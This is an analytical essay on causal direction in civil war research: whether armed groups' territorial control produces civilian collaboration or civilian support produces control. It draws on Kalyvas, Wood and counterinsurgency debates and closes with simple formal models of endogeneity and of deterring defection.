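# Does control produce civilian support, or support produce control? Causal direction in civil war research

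## Control, collaboration and sympathy, and why their order is hard to establish

In civil wars, civilians tend to help whichever armed group controls the place where they live. In government-held districts they pay taxes, send their sons to the army and report strangers to the police, while in rebel-held districts they feed the rebels and keep quiet about where the rebels sleep. The historian Michael Seidman, writing about Spain in the 1930s, called this habit "geographical loyalty". The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), collected examples of it from conflicts as far apart as the American Revolution and Afghanistan.

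Few scholars dispute that armed groups tend to receive more civilian help in the areas they control, but they disagree about why. A group may receive help because it controls an area, or it may control the area because people there helped it. A map of the war would look much the same in either case.

Most of the research concerns irregular war, in which the weaker side avoids direct battle with the state's army and fights from among the civilian population. Conventional wars divide a country along a front, but irregular wars split it into a patchwork that looks more fragmented the more detailed the map. Kalyvas classifies areas by who can move around and govern in them. The incumbent (the government or an occupying power) controls an area if its troops and officials can travel there safely day and night. Insurgents, the side challenging the incumbent, control an area if they can keep those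 officials out around the clock, so that the state can neither tax nor conscript. Areas between these two extremes are contested. In the German-occupied Soviet Union, for example, a garrison might nominally hold a district that partisans raided after dark. A later article by Kalyvas, *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), divides the range into five zones, with full control by either side at the ends and three degrees of contested control in the middle.

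Civilians matter so much in these wars because they know who the fighters are. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. An army that cannot find insurgents needs civilians to identify them, and the insurgents need those civilians to stay silent.

Control means the extent to which an armed group can establish exclusive rule over a place. It requires more than having soldiers nearby. An army that sweeps through a village at noon and returns to barracks by dusk has very little control there. Collaboration means acts that help an armed group, such as giving information, food, shelter, taxes or recruits, whatever the motive. The term implies no blame here. A peasant who feeds guerrillas gladly and one who feeds them at gunpoint are both collaborating. Sympathy is a civilian's private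 preference for one side, which much of the literature calls attitudinal support.

Defection means helping the rival of the group that controls the place where one lives. It ranges from secretly informing to a whole village openly raising a militia for the other side. Tax evasion and flight also hurt the group in control, which often punishes them as treachery, but they are not defection in this sense. Even a few defectors can be useful to the rival. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a government-held hamlet, so a hamlet could look entirely loyal while someone there passed them information.

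### Why help does not reveal sympathy

Hiep Hoa, a village in South Vietnam, illustrates the difficulty. In an account of the war that Kalyvas quotes, Herrington describes a rice farmer there who might sit under a banner at a midnight antigovernment rally, acting the part of an outraged peasant while a communist organiser watched. The next morning the same man could send his children to the new government school and walk to the village office to vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong reported that 90 percent of the villagers had actively backed the revolution. The village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communists. If both reports were accurate and covered the same people, at least 85 percent of the villagers had both actively backed the revolution and voted.

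Each side may have counted accurately, but both reported acts of collaboration as sympathy. The farmer's conduct is consistent with favouring the Vietcong, favouring the government, or wanting both to go away.

Even taking up arms is weaker evidence of conviction than it may seem. Kalyvas cites Jankowski's study, based on judicial records, of Frenchmen in the Milice, the militia that fought the Resistance for the collaborationist Vichy regime. Between a quarter and a third had joined to escape labour conscription to Germany, and Jankowski put the share who joined out of conviction at close to 5 percent. That last figure may be too low, because men explaining themselves to a court had reason to play down their beliefs. But geography supports the general point, since young men avoiding the same labour draft were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city and the Resistance if they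 lived in the countryside.

Rebels can also rule effectively where few people sympathize with them. Greek communist rebels kidnapped the BBC correspondent Kenneth Matthews in 1948, and after his release he told British officials that the rebels ran their territory simply and well, but he doubted that more than 1 percent of the people there really favoured them. As a former captive, he was not the best judge of the rebels' popularity. However, he also said that most people would settle down under rebel rule, without enjoying it, if they thought it would last, which a merely hostile witness might have left out.

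Observers tend to rely on their own politics when they infer civilians' preferences from their actions. Kalyvas notes that writers who favoured the rebels in a given war interpreted help for the rebels as sincere and help for the government as coerced, while writers who favoured the government interpreted the same behaviour the opposite way.

### Four explanations of the same pattern

Suppose a researcher grades 200 villages for insurgent control, counts the people in each who help the insurgents, and finds more helpers where control is stronger. At least four explanations fit this pattern.

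Control may cause collaboration. Once a group controls a village, it can punish people who help its enemy and protect its own helpers, so villagers who want to survive collaborate with it. On this account, the villagers would have helped the other side just as readily if it had arrived in strength.

Sympathy may instead cause control. People who already favour a group hide its fighters and warn them of patrols, so the group gains ground where it has friends and loses it elsewhere. The historian Vladimir Brovkin made a similar argument about the Russian Civil War, writing that an army of 100,000 could not have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months without universal resentment of the previous administration. His inference is reasonable, though a collapsing state also falls quickly to small armies. Kalyvas offers Spain as a counterexample, because outside Catalonia and the Basque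 country, prewar political preferences predicted poorly which side held which area in the first months of the war.

A third factor may produce both control and support. Rubin (2018), in *Rebel Territorial Control and Civilian Collective Action in Civil War*, points to how well a community can act together, which depends on its social networks. A close-knit village can gather information and resources efficiently, so armed groups have more reason to want control of it and receive more help once they have it. Terrain and remoteness can work in a similar way, because a place the state barely reaches is easy to seize and its people may have little reason to support the state. When the RENAMO insurgents moved into the Mariri area of northern Mozambique, government policies had already alienated the local chief, who welcomed them. The area was also far from the nearest towns and had thick forest,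 water and a mountain full of caves.

Finally, support in a place can change because its population changes, without anyone being persuaded or frightened into a different view. Suppose 60 of a village's 100 adults prefer the insurgents and 40 the government. If the insurgents take over and 30 government supporters flee, support for the insurgents rises from 60 percent to 86 percent (60 of the remaining 70). Armed groups sometimes cause such changes deliberately. Steele (2011), in *Electing Displacement*, argues from voter censuses and election returns in Apartadó, Colombia, that armed groups learned from elections where disloyal civilians lived, then drove them out to gain control of the territory. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's summary of Steele's later book, groups emptied some neighbourhoods and left others almost untouched, although the residents were racially, ethnically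 and economically very similar.

These explanations can all be true of one village in one year. In Colombia in the 1940s, Liberal bands took over Conservative villages, the most active Conservatives died or fled, and the remaining villagers switched party. A change in the Liberal share of a village's population would reflect the deaths and departures as well as the conversions.

Social scientists call this problem endogeneity, which means that a supposed cause is itself shaped by the outcome, or by something that also shapes the outcome. If villagers' help allowed the insurgents to take the village, then collaboration produced control, and a researcher who credits control with producing collaboration has mistaken the effect for the cause. This is called reverse causation. If forest cover or tight social networks raised both control and collaboration, the researcher has missed a confounder,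 a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Studying 2,000 villages instead of 200 would make the estimated correlation more precise but no easier to interpret.

A change in control that had nothing to do with the village would help separate these explanations. For example, a government might pull its garrison out of a district because of a crisis at the other end of the country, and researchers might then keep track of the same individuals. If the garrison's presance was producing their collaboration, tips to the police should nearly stop within weeks, before opinions have had much reason to change. If sympathy was producing it, many people should keep helping the government at their own risk. If the village's networks or terrain explained both control and collaboration, the garrison's departure alone should make little difference. If the rate of collaboration had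 been inflated because some residents had fled earlier, it should change when they return, even if no individual behaves differently. Such withdrawals are rare because commanders usually consider the local population carefully before they leave.

### From "hearts and minds" to Kalyvas

Soldiers argued about whether sympathy or control comes first long before political scientists did. In 1952 General Sir Gerald Templer, who ran Britain's campaign against communist insurgents in Malaya, said that the answer lay "in the hearts and minds of the people" and not in pouring more troops into the jungle. He said the shooting was 25 percent of the trouble and getting the people behind the government was the other 75. Paul Dixon's *'Hearts and Minds'?* (2009) traces how British writers built a doctrine on the Malayan experience. In that doctrine, sympathy came before control: good government, persuasion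 and minimum force would win over the population, which would then supply the intelligence that exposed the insurgents. President Lyndon Johnson borrowed the phrase "hearts and minds" for Vietnam in 1965.

Proponents of the "hearts and minds" doctrine also thought that people would leave the insurgents only if they believed the government was going to win, and that otherwise they might side with the insurgents as their future rulers. That is much closer to the view that power comes first. Dixon argues that the Malayan campaign was highly coercive, involved human rights abuses and does not fit the phrase "hearts and minds" at all. By 1968 Templer was calling it "that nauseating phrase I think I invented".

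The first sustained criticism came from RAND, the American research organisation. The economist Charles Wolf questioned the need for popular support in *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (1965), and five years later Leites and Wolf set out a full alternative in *Rebellion and Authority* (1970). They treated an insurgency as a system that turns inputs such as recruits, food and information into attacks. On this view, an insurgency depends on how easily it can get these inputs, and a government can make them harder to get without becoming popular. As Arsenault (2020) recounts in *Revisiting an Alternative Approach to Fighting Small Wars*, they thought hearts-and-minds programmes put too much weight on the demand for rebellion and too little on its supply.

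Leites and Wolf still allowed for sympathy, and measured a person's preference for or against the rebellion by the size of the reward or penalty needed to get the desired behaviour. An opponent needs a larger reward or threat than a sympathiser does, but either will help if it is large enough. They treated winning people over as a long-run goal, and warned that a government which neglected the short run might not survive to pursue it.

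Kalyvas's 2006 book hypothesized that the more control a group has in an area, the more civilians there collaborate with it, then asked, "Does control spawn collaboration or is it the other way around?" He answered that the two reinforce each other. In his account, prewar preferences and military resources together determine who controls which areas at the start of a war, but control increasingly overrides those preferences as the war goes on, mainly because violence makes survival most people's first concern. He called his evidence for this claim anecdotal and did not consider the question settled. The book was still widely cited, with 6,078 citations counted in *The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2023), a retrospective review.

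### What depends on the answer

Governments have committed a great deal of money and many lives to policies based on one answer or the other. The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006 largely followed the older doctrine. In a 2008 symposium, *The New U.S. Army/Marine Corps Counterinsurgency Field Manual as Political Science*, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle objected that the manual assumed a large uncommitted public that better services and security could win over. In a war between ethnic or religious communities, that public may hardly exist. In the same symposium, Kalyvas remarked that winning hearts and minds often comes second in practice to violence and establishing control, and was surprised that the manual omitted Leites and Wolf.

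Biddle's main example was Iraq. By the time he wrote, more than 80,000 Iraqis, many of them former Sunni insurgents, had joined local ceasefire groups, and violence had fallen sharply. He gave some credit to the additional American troops, but put at least as much weight on the Sunnis' defeat by Shiite militias in 2006, which changed their view of who would win, and on the brutality of their al-Qaeda allies. Most of the new groups guarded their own neighbourhoods because they still distrusted the government's forces, so their opinion of the government had apparently changed very little despite the great change in their behaviour.

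In *The "Hearts and Minds" Fallacy*, Hazelton (2017) goes further than Kalyvas or Biddle. She argues that governments beat insurgencies by buying off rival elites and using force, including against civilians, and that they need neither broad reform nor popular support. If she is right, schools and clean courts may be worth having for their own sake but will not win the war. If sympathy comes first, a government that follows her account will create enemies for itself. Where flight explains most of the link between control and support, a "pacified" district may be one whose opponents have fled to camps elsewhere.

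Claims that a movement is popular are uncertain for the same reason. Voting, paying taxes and fighting are all forms of collaboration, and they can be misleading evidence of sympathy. Between 1954 and 1962, the Algerians fighting for independence never outnumbered those fighting on the French side, yet few people today would take that as a measure of how Algerians felt about French rule. The absence of revolt is no more reliable as a sign of support. Mozambique's government moved peasants into new villages that they hated, and thousands joined RENAMO, in part for the chance to destroy the villages, once the insurgents were strong enough to keep the army out. Kalyvas notes that Tanzanians disliked their own government's new villages just as strongly. No armed group was challenging the state there, and no insurgency followed.

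## Arguments for each causal direction

Kalyvas's *A Theory of Irregular War II*, a chapter of his 2006 book, presents the fullest case for control as the cause. Its Proposition 1 restates his hypothesis that collaboration with a group rises as the group's control increases, and adds that defection falls. The proposition concerns rates, so a few informers in a well-garrisoned town do not refute it. It does not cover civilians' attitudes.

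On its own, Proposition 1 describes a correlation, which someone who believes that sympathy comes first could accept. Kalyvas makes the causal claim in the surrounding argument. He accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other, but he rejects the view that control comes only from collaboration and never shapes it. He also rejects the view that a wartime map of control shows what the majority wanted before the war. In his account, prewar preferences help determine who controls which places at the outset but matter less as the war goes on.

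Control matters more as a war goes on, he argues, because war uses up the goods a group could offer to win people over. The Vietcong could hand out land that richer peasants had abandoned, but the insecurity that drove the owners away also made the land dangerous and unprofitable to farm. Threats remain easy to make, and tired, frightened people help the group they fear rather than the group they like. This is plausible, although the same book contains evidence that war can also strengthen preferences, since revenge was a central motive for men who joined government militias.

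Kalyvas separates the two influences by placing them in a time sequence. Insurgents take control of a village at t1, because of military success at t0, because people there already favoured them, or both. Collaboration with the insurgents rises at t2. At t3 the army counterattacks, drives them out and takes control by purely military means. At t4 the villagers collaborate with the army, even though they may have preferred the insurgents. If the army stays for a long time, their preferences may shift towards it at t5.

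Either explanation fits the events up to t2. At t4 the villagers act against their preferences, so their preferences cannot explain their conduct. By t5 their conduct matches their preferences again. A researcher who first visited the village at t5 would find people who liked the army and helped it, and might conclude that the army held the village because it was popular.

The sequence is an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the army needed only force at t3. Armies also need guides and informers. If a few villagers had told the army where the insurgents slept, collaboration would have helped to produce control at that step too. British reports from the Peloponnese in February 1949, which Kalyvas quotes, describe something close to the step from t3 to t4. Civilians were surly for the first few days after government troops arrived, but became cooperative, especially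 in providing intelligence, once they realised that the troops meant to stay. A few days is too short for many people to have changed their politics. But a British report three months earlier had described most people in the region as anti-communist at heart, so the troops' presence may have freed these villagers to help the side they already preferred.

### Seven ways control can produce collaboration

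Kalyvas lists seven mechanisms. Some change only what people do, while others can also change which side they want to win.

Coercion is the most direct way for control to produce support. A group that controls a village can find and punish the people who help its enemy. Some opponents die, some flee, some change sides, and most other people comply. This depends on control because a threat deters only those who expect the group to be there to carry it out. Coercion mainly changes behaviour. John Shy, a historian of the American Revolution, wrote of the "brutally direct effects on behavior, if not on opinions, of military power". Coercion works even if people don't come to prefer the group that rules them, though some may.

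A group in control can also shield its helpers from the rival. German officials in occupied Ukraine reported that villagers who might have worked with them had no protection from the partisans unless a garrison was nearby, and that occasional patrols were not enough. Shielding changes only behaviour, and the direction of the change depends on sympathy. In Long An province in South Vietnam, many people favoured the communists before 1960 but would not help them openly while the government was present. Once the government was gone, far more people joined the Communist Party and the groups it ran. Control determined when these people acted, but the communists would have gained much less help from the same change if people had favoured the government.

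When one side rules for many years, people may grow up knowing no other ruler, and their sympathies slowly change. The anthropologist Joseba Zulaika used the term "mechanical ascription" for the result, in which the group controls what people hear and joining it becomes the ordinary thing for a young man to do. When the writer Kevin Toolis asked a family in Northern Ireland why their son had joined the IRA, they could hardly make sense of the question. Families also tend to support the side their sons are fighting for. In a Spanish town that fell in the Nationalist zone, the generation in power before the civil war had been split between Republicans and Nationalists, but the next generation was solidly Nationalist.

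Church records from the same town show that behaviour can change much faster. The number of people who failed to perform their Easter duties fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Kalyvas attributes the initial change to repression and fear, and the killing of local Republican leaders must also have removed some of the non-attenders. A lasting change of attitude need not favour the state that eventually wins. *Rebel Governance and Development* (Bandiera, Dinarte-Diaz and colleagues, 2023) links temporary guerrilla control in El Salvador to distrust that persisted after the war.

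Control also affects whom people expect to win. Someone who thinks the insurgents will govern the country in two years has reason to be on good terms with them now, even if no insurgent is threatening anyone. A Taliban fighter who switched to the Northern Alliance in 2001 said he had joined each side because it was stronger at the time. Kalyvas calls this mechanism credibility, and it can change people's behavior without changing their sympathies. Expectations about the whole war can also change how people behave in a place before anyone takes it. News of the British surrender at Yorktown in 1781, for example, disheartened loyalists in North Carolina.

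A group that controls an area can provide benefits such as land, courts and lower rents. In the Mekong Delta, the Vietcong carried out land reform where they had control rather than where landlords exploited peasants most. Rents were lower where the Vietcong were stronger, while peasants near main roads and military posts paid much more. Groups offer such benefits to win loyalty, and a family that owns a field for the first time may well become sympathetic. This reverses the order in "hearts and minds", because the group needs control before it can deliver benefits. The effect should weaken as the war drains the local economy.

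Once a group has a settled administration, it can monitor the inhabitants by registering them, listing who belongs in each house and noticing strangers. A German report of 1942 found that reliable mayors and local police, who screened all newcomers to a district, prevented new partisan bands from forming there. Monitoring changes only behaviour. It makes coercion more effective because a group that knows who its enemies are can threaten them and leave other people alone.

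Finally, a place's reputation for supporting one side can lead its residents to support that side. If insurgents happen to hold a village early in the war, the army may treat everyone there as an insurgent, and the villagers then need the insurgents' protection, whatever they thought of them before. On the Philippine island of Leyte during the Second World War, some guerrillas assumed that the residents of Tacloban were pro-Japanese because their town had a Japanese garrison, and threatened to kill them. The residents came to fear and dislike the guerrillas. A reputation changes people's behaviour at once and can also change their sympathies, partly by giving them good reason to hate the other side.

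### Whether geography settles the direction

Kalyvas argues that control produces collaboration, and that military effectiveness, which geography often determines, helps produce control. Governments tend to hold towns, plains and main roads, while insurgents hold mountains, forests and swamps. A curfew is easy to enforce in a town, but an army policing hundreds of scattered hamlets must send out small detachments, which are easy to ambush. He argues that this pattern persists even where insurgents have their supporters in the cities and face a hostile countryside. Since political preferences are unlikely to shape geography, he considers the direction of causation obvious.

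Some of his evidence comes from one region of northern Greece, where the Communist Party's vote in 1936 poorly predicted how many men from a village joined the communist-led resistance in 1942–44. Distance from the main garrison town predicted it almost perfectly, with more men joining from villages further away. Prewar preferences seemed to explain only the differences between villages at the same distance.

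Villagers' opinions do not determine terrain, so reverse causation cannot explain why insurgents are strong in mountainous areas. But terrain would isolate the effect of control only if it influenced collaboration through control alone, and mountains may also shape preferences, if only because the state rarely reaches them. Kalyvas himself mentions rural norms of solidarity and honour that discourage denunciation, traditions of banditry and rebellion, and subsistence farming, which he says favours armed resistance more than wage labour does. Any of these could make people readier to help rebels at a given level of control. He also accepts that prewar divisions and geography reinforce each other where an ethnic minority lives clustered in rough terrain. Terrain cannot separate the two explanations in those places.

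Distance from a garrison is an even less reliable guide than altitude, because people decide where garrisons and roads go. In 1921 an American officer in the Dominican Republic argued for a new highway, saying it would help stifle the insurgency. If governments place troops and roads with the population's loyalties in mind, distance partly reflects those loyalties.

Kalyvas can reply with places where prewar opinion and wartime control diverged. Confederate guerrillas operated in the Appalachians and the Ozarks, where most of the Confederacy's Union sympathisers lived. In Nicaragua, many mountain areas that had supported the Sandinista rebels in the 1970s supported the contras in the 1980s, when the Sandinistas governed and held the towns. The Appalachian case counts against the view that sympathy produces control. The Nicaraguan case is weaker evidence, because mountain villagers who resented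 whoever governed from the towns would have backed both rebellions out of conviction.

Garrisoned towns in the American South during the Civil War are stronger evidence that control produces collaboration. Their residents hated the Union troops and were short of food, housing and work, yet armed resistance was not a realistic option. Geography had not made them sympathetic to the Union, so sympathy does not explain why they stayed quiet. Staying quiet is only a minimal form of collaboration, though, and does not show that they would have volunteered information.

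### The case for support coming first

The opposing argument, that support produces control, starts with how an armed group enters a village. Twenty guerrillas arriving in a government-held district must get food, shelter and warning of patrols from residents when they can protect hardly anyone and have little power to punish. Protection and monitoring therefore cannot explain why the first helpers take the risk, and coercion can explain it only if the guerrillas are willing to coerce people who could report them the next morning.

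Sympathisers then make further gains possible by pointing out the government's informers. Once the insurgents have killed those informers or frightened them off, the army no longer knows where to look. Sympathisers also supply recruits who know the paths and the families. Kalyvas notes that most members of rebel movements come from the region where they fight. He quotes an IRA man who said the organisation was irrelevant without the community, which fed and hid its members. Residents may have been helping for months before an outside observer would describe the village as insurgent-controlled.

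This argument does not require majority support. Kalyvas cites estimates that active and militant supporters make up about 5 percent of a population, and an average across seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 was 7 percent. Bosnia and Herzegovina had only 830 Communists when the Axis invaded in April 1941, but the communist partisans became very successful there. A committed minority in the right villages may be enough to produce control. Kalyvas's counterexamples from prewar elections are evidence against the idea that the more popular side gains control, but they barely weaken this narrower claim. His own theory also assumes that a few people are strongly committed and that the rest shift their behaviour.

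Besides his inference from the speed of the conquest, Brovkin makes the broader claim that popular attitudes matter far more in a civil war than military and strategic factors. An army that local people welcome gains resources, while an unwelcome one has to use troops to police the territory it conquers. Suppose an army of 1,000 takes 20 villages. If each village is hostile and needs a garrison of 40, only 200 soldiers are left to advance. If each is friendly and needs only 5, 900 are left, and the army would soon control far more territory. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) builds the same advantage into a formal model, in which civilians' loyalties stay fixed even under occupation.

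Such a model leaves out the possibility that occupation changes loyalties, and Brovkin's own material suggests that many loyalties in Russia were far from fixed. He reports that the same man might serve in the Red, White and Green armies in turn. Local committees appointed by the Bolsheviks went over to the insurgents. The resentment in his argument was also directed at the previous administration. It may explain why the old rulers fell so quickly, but it does not necessarily mean that people wanted the army that replaced them.

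In *A political geography of revolution*, a study of China, Vietnam and Thailand, McColl (1967) argues, in a passage that Kalyvas quotes, that political objectives clearly override the advantages of terrain in determining where insurgents place their bases. If so, geography is a less independent cause of control than it seems. But these political objectives need not depend on popular support. Rebels might choose a district because it threatens the capital or because two provincial governments neglect their common border. The Chinese Communists rebuilt their movement in remote border areas where they had had little or no prewar support, so choosing a politically useful base does not show that its residents were sympathetic.

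### Moral commitment in El Salvador

*Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador* (Wood 2003) provides the most detailed evidence that conviction can matter. Wood interviewed campesinos (poor rural people) during and just after the war between the government and the insurgent FMLN. The war killed more than 75,000 people in a country of five million. The UN-sponsored truth commission attributed more than 85 percent of the serious violence it analysed to state agents or people acting under their direction. Campesinos who gave the guerrillas tortillas or information knew they risked such violence.

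Wood finds the usual explanations for taking such a risk inadequate. Class does not explain it, because campesinos who helped the FMLN and those who informed for the government came from equally varied backgrounds. Material reward does not explain it either, because from about 1984 anyone who stayed in the contested areas could farm abandoned land, whether or not they helped the guerrillas. About two-thirds of the campesinos in her case-study areas did so without actively supporting the insurgents. The FMLN also could not offer its helpers much protection for most of the war.

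That left moral and emotional motives. Many supporters had come to believe that social justice was God's will, and brutal repression made them want to defy the authorities. One member of a land defence committee told Wood that the war had won them "that we not be seen as slaves". In a later passage, which Milan quotes in *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96*, she wrote that taking part had value even though victory was unlikely. If that is right, the credibility mechanism does not explain these people's support, since they were helping a side they might well have expected to lose.

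Wood also links campesino support to control, crediting it with much of the FMLN's expansion early in the war. At the Hacienda La Normandía, the government expropriated a large estate and set up a cooperative of former employees, hoping to draw them away from the insurgency. Some members kept helping the FMLN covertly. Obedience to whoever held power does not easily explain this, although both sides kept forces in the region and Proposition 1 allows for some defection where control is divided.

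Control played a larger part at a neighbouring estate, the Hacienda California. In 1983 residents began secretly planting corn there. When the government tightened its control of the nearby town, they paid rent to the owners. They seized the estate only in 1991, and when they blocked the coastal highway that September to defend their occupation, the presence of journalists and United Nations observers made the blockade less dangerous. Their sense of injustice may have been constant, but what they did about it varied with the risk. In Wood's evidence, conviction helps explain who acted and why, while the balance of force better explains when they acted openly.

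A more basic objection is that taking the risk of joining a rebellion may not show sincere support. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argue that staying out can be about as dangerous as joining. When an army kills people indiscriminately, an uninvolved farmer may be safer with the guerrillas, who have weapons and lookouts, and may join simply to survive. Their evidence includes records from the Phoenix Program, a campaign of targeted violence against the Vietcong, and data on the whole population of one region in the Greek Civil War. They do not claim the risks are always equal, and they could not observe each person's costs and benefits.

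That objection applies best to El Salvador between about 1979 and 1983, when state violence was most arbitrary. It applies less well to the later years, when violence had declined, most campesinos stayed without helping either side, and leaders of land occupations were still especially likely to be killed. Wood's argument for conviction is strongest for those later years. Her interviews were retrospective, though, and people who took part in a rebellion may remember their motives as nobler than they were. It helps that she also interviewed people who had stayed out.

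### Community networks

Whether people act on their preference for one side often depends on their neighbours. Roger Petersen's *Resistance and Rebellion* (2001), on Eastern Europe, places participation on a range that includes neutrality and explains movement along it by the ties between people. Family ties are often the clearest. Peter Hart's study of IRA unit rolls from 1916–23 found that brothers made up between 37 and 58 percent of the battalions examined. Former contras in Nicaragua had an average of five other relatives in the contra army.

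Small differences in a network can have large effects. Suppose that in a hamlet of ten households, the first will hide a guerrilla whatever the others do, the second will do so if one other household already does, the third if two do, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up helping. If the first household moves away, none of the remaining nine will start, although their opinion of the guerrillas has not changed. Two hamlets with almost identical sympathies could therefore give very different amounts of help, and the guerrillas might take one and never establish themselves in the other.

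The role of networks supports the case that civilians can produce control, but they do so partly through their capacity to act together, not through sympathy alone. This is close to Rubin's argument about collective action. Networks can also spread help for a group that arrived by force. For example, once an army has conscripted a valley's eldest sons, their brothers and parents have a reason to support it. Dense ties are not always necessary, though. Wood found little sign of strong prewar networks among Salvadoran campesinos, whose traditional communities had broken up decades earlier as landlords concentrated their holdings and people left to find work.

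### Evidence that could separate the two cases

Much of the evidence fits both arguments. In April 1964 the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that the South Vietnamese government had the allegiance of probably no more than 30 percent of the people and controlled not much more than a quarter of the territory. One would expect similar figures whether support produced control or control produced support. An insurgent group could grow rapidly because it voiced a widespread grievance or because each recruit brought in relatives and neighbours. Those who rush to join after a victory might be sympathisers who finally see some hope, or opportunists.

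Help given to a group before it can reward, protect or punish anyone is better evidence that support comes first. The chief in Mozambique's Mariri area welcomed the RENAMO insurgents before they could protect him. Kalyvas points out that tens of thousands of people then moved into the area under the cover of RENAMO's weapons, and could not have rebelled without those weapons. So the chief's welcome shows that some sympathy came first, but much more collaboration became possible under armed protection.

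Researchers can also test the effect of control where a new ruler's takeover makes people like that ruler less. When the South Vietnamese government forced peasants into refugee camps, it turned many of them into Vietcong sympathisers. Most nevertheless collaborated with the authorities in the camps, which never became a serious security problem. This is among the best evidence that control affects behaviour even when sympathy moves the other way, though relocation also took the refugees away from the guerrillas they might have helped.

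Military defeat tests civilian support much as the withdrawal of a garrison does, since only committed people should go on helping the losing side. *People's Wars*, which compares six insurgencies, including those in China, Malaya and Vietnam, suggests that whether civilians keep helping insurgents after a defeat depends on how the insurgents governed. Where insurgents built only a narrow coalition, compliance rested entirely on coercion, and civilians defected to the government after battlefield defeats.

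It would also help to know who the defectors were. If control alone explained behaviour, secret informers against the ruling group would be about as likely to have supported it before the war as to have opposed it, given similar opportunities and risks. If they came mostly from its prewar opponents, sympathy would still be affecting behaviour, even in a town where nearly everyone seemed obedient.

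Kalyvas proposes a comparison from Navarre, in northern Spain, during the Napoleonic occupation. The historian John Tone had contrasted Echauri, a mountain village that resisted the French, with Corella, a town that collaborated. Tone attributed Echauri's resistance to solid community institutions that sheltered people from the French regime, and Corella's collaboration to the character of its elites. But the two places also differed in how easily French troops could control them. Kalyvas argues that researchers should look for a village with institutions like Echauri's that lay just outside a French garrison. He predicts that such a village would have collaborated.

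## Models of mutual causation and the errors they predict

If control and collaboration reinforce each other, as Kalyvas believes, a comparison of many villages will usually give the wrong estimate of control's effect on collaboration. Simple algebra gives the size of the error.

### A two-equation example

Let C be the government's control of a village and S the collaboration it receives there, both measured as differences from the average village. Suppose that:

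S = aC + u

C = bS + v

The number a is the extra collaboration that one more unit of control produces, and b is the extra control that one more unit of collaboration produces. The term u includes everything else that affects collaboration, such as sympathy, and v includes everything else that affects control, such as terrain or the number of troops nearby. Assume for now that u and v are independent and have the same variance across villages.

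Substituting each equation into the other gives:

C = (v + bu) / (1 − ab)

S = (u + av) / (1 − ab)

Unless b is zero, u now affects control. Sympathy for the government brings villages under firmer government control, so a researcher who compares firmly and loosely held villages is also comparing friendly and unfriendly ones.

The usual method is regression, which fits a straight line predicting S from C. The line's slope is the covariance of S and C divided by the variance of C. The covariance is (a + b) times some factor, and the variance is (1 + b²) times the same factor, so the slope is (a + b)/(1 + b²).

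| What happens in the villages | a | b | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control produces collaboration | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Collaboration produces control | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Each produces the other | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Control produces collaboration, but troops go where people help least | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.08 |

A slope of 0.40 between control and collaboration doesn't show which one produces the other. The direction matters to a general because a new garrison would bring in more help only if control produces collaboration. When each produces the other, the slope is 0.72, nearly double the true effect of control. When the army sends its troops to the least cooperative villages, garrisons appear to reduce collaboration slightly even though each one increases it.

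A confounder can produce the same slope with no causation in either direction. If a and b are zero but u and v have a correlation of 0.4, the slope is again 0.40. Such a correlation might arise because close-knit villages are both easier to hold and better at organising help.

However many villages there are, the data provide only three quantities: the variance of C, the variance of S and their covariance. These are too few to determine the model's four unknowns, and there are four because outside a worked example nobody knows that u and v have equal variances. Measuring control a month before collaboration does not help much, since a village's sympathies last longer than a month and will already have affected the earlier level of control.

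### How much control stops defection

The two equations don't explain why anyone would respond to control. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) turns Kalyvas's theory into a game, then combines it with James Fearon's analysis of war as a failure of bargaining between armed groups.

The basic game has two players, an armed group and the civilians living under it. The group's control is a number, α, between 0 and 1. The civilians decide whether to defect, which means passing information to the group's rival. An attempt to defect alerts the group, which rounds up suspects and either kills or releases them. The suspects are the real defectors with probability α and innocent people otherwise. This probability rises with control because a group with more control gets better information.

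| Outcome | Civilians' payoff | Group's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No defection | 0 | α |
| Defection, suspects released | r | α − s |
| Defection, defectors killed | −1 | α |
| Defection, innocent people killed | r | α − s − c |

Here r is the civilians' incentive to defect, s is the damage a successful defection does to the group, and c is the harm to the group from killing the wrong people, including the anger this causes at home and abroad. The incentive can come from sympathy for the rival, but also from money, a private grudge or fear.

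Suppose the civilians expect the group to kill its suspects. If they defect, they die with probability α and gain r with probability 1 − α. If they do not, they get zero. They therefore defect as long as −α + (1 − α)r ≥ 0, or equivalently α ≤ r/(1 + r), and stop once control passes that level.

Defection stops when control exceeds one third if r = 0.5, but two thirds if r = 2, so a group needs more control where people are more hostile to it. Because the model sets the loss from death at 1, an r of 2 describes someone who values helping the rival twice as much as staying alive. For anyone who values their life more than the cause, r is below 1 and the threshold is below one half. Taken literally, the model implies that a group with half control could deter everyone from defecting except people willing to die for the cause.

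The group must also be willing to carry out its threat. Killing suspects pays only if α exceeds c/(s + c). With s = 0.4 and c = 0.1, that level is 0.2, which gives three outcomes:

- When control is 0.2 or less, civilians defect and the group releases its suspects, because it would probably kill the wrong people.
- When control is above 0.2 but no higher than r/(1 + r), civilians defect and the group kills suspects.
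- When control is above r/(1 + r), nobody defects, so the group has nobody to kill.

Killing occurs in the range from 0.2 to one third if r is 0.5, and from 0.2 to two thirds if r is 2. This range disappears if c is at least s times r. In that case, civilians stop defecting as soon as the threat becomes credible, at c/(s + c).

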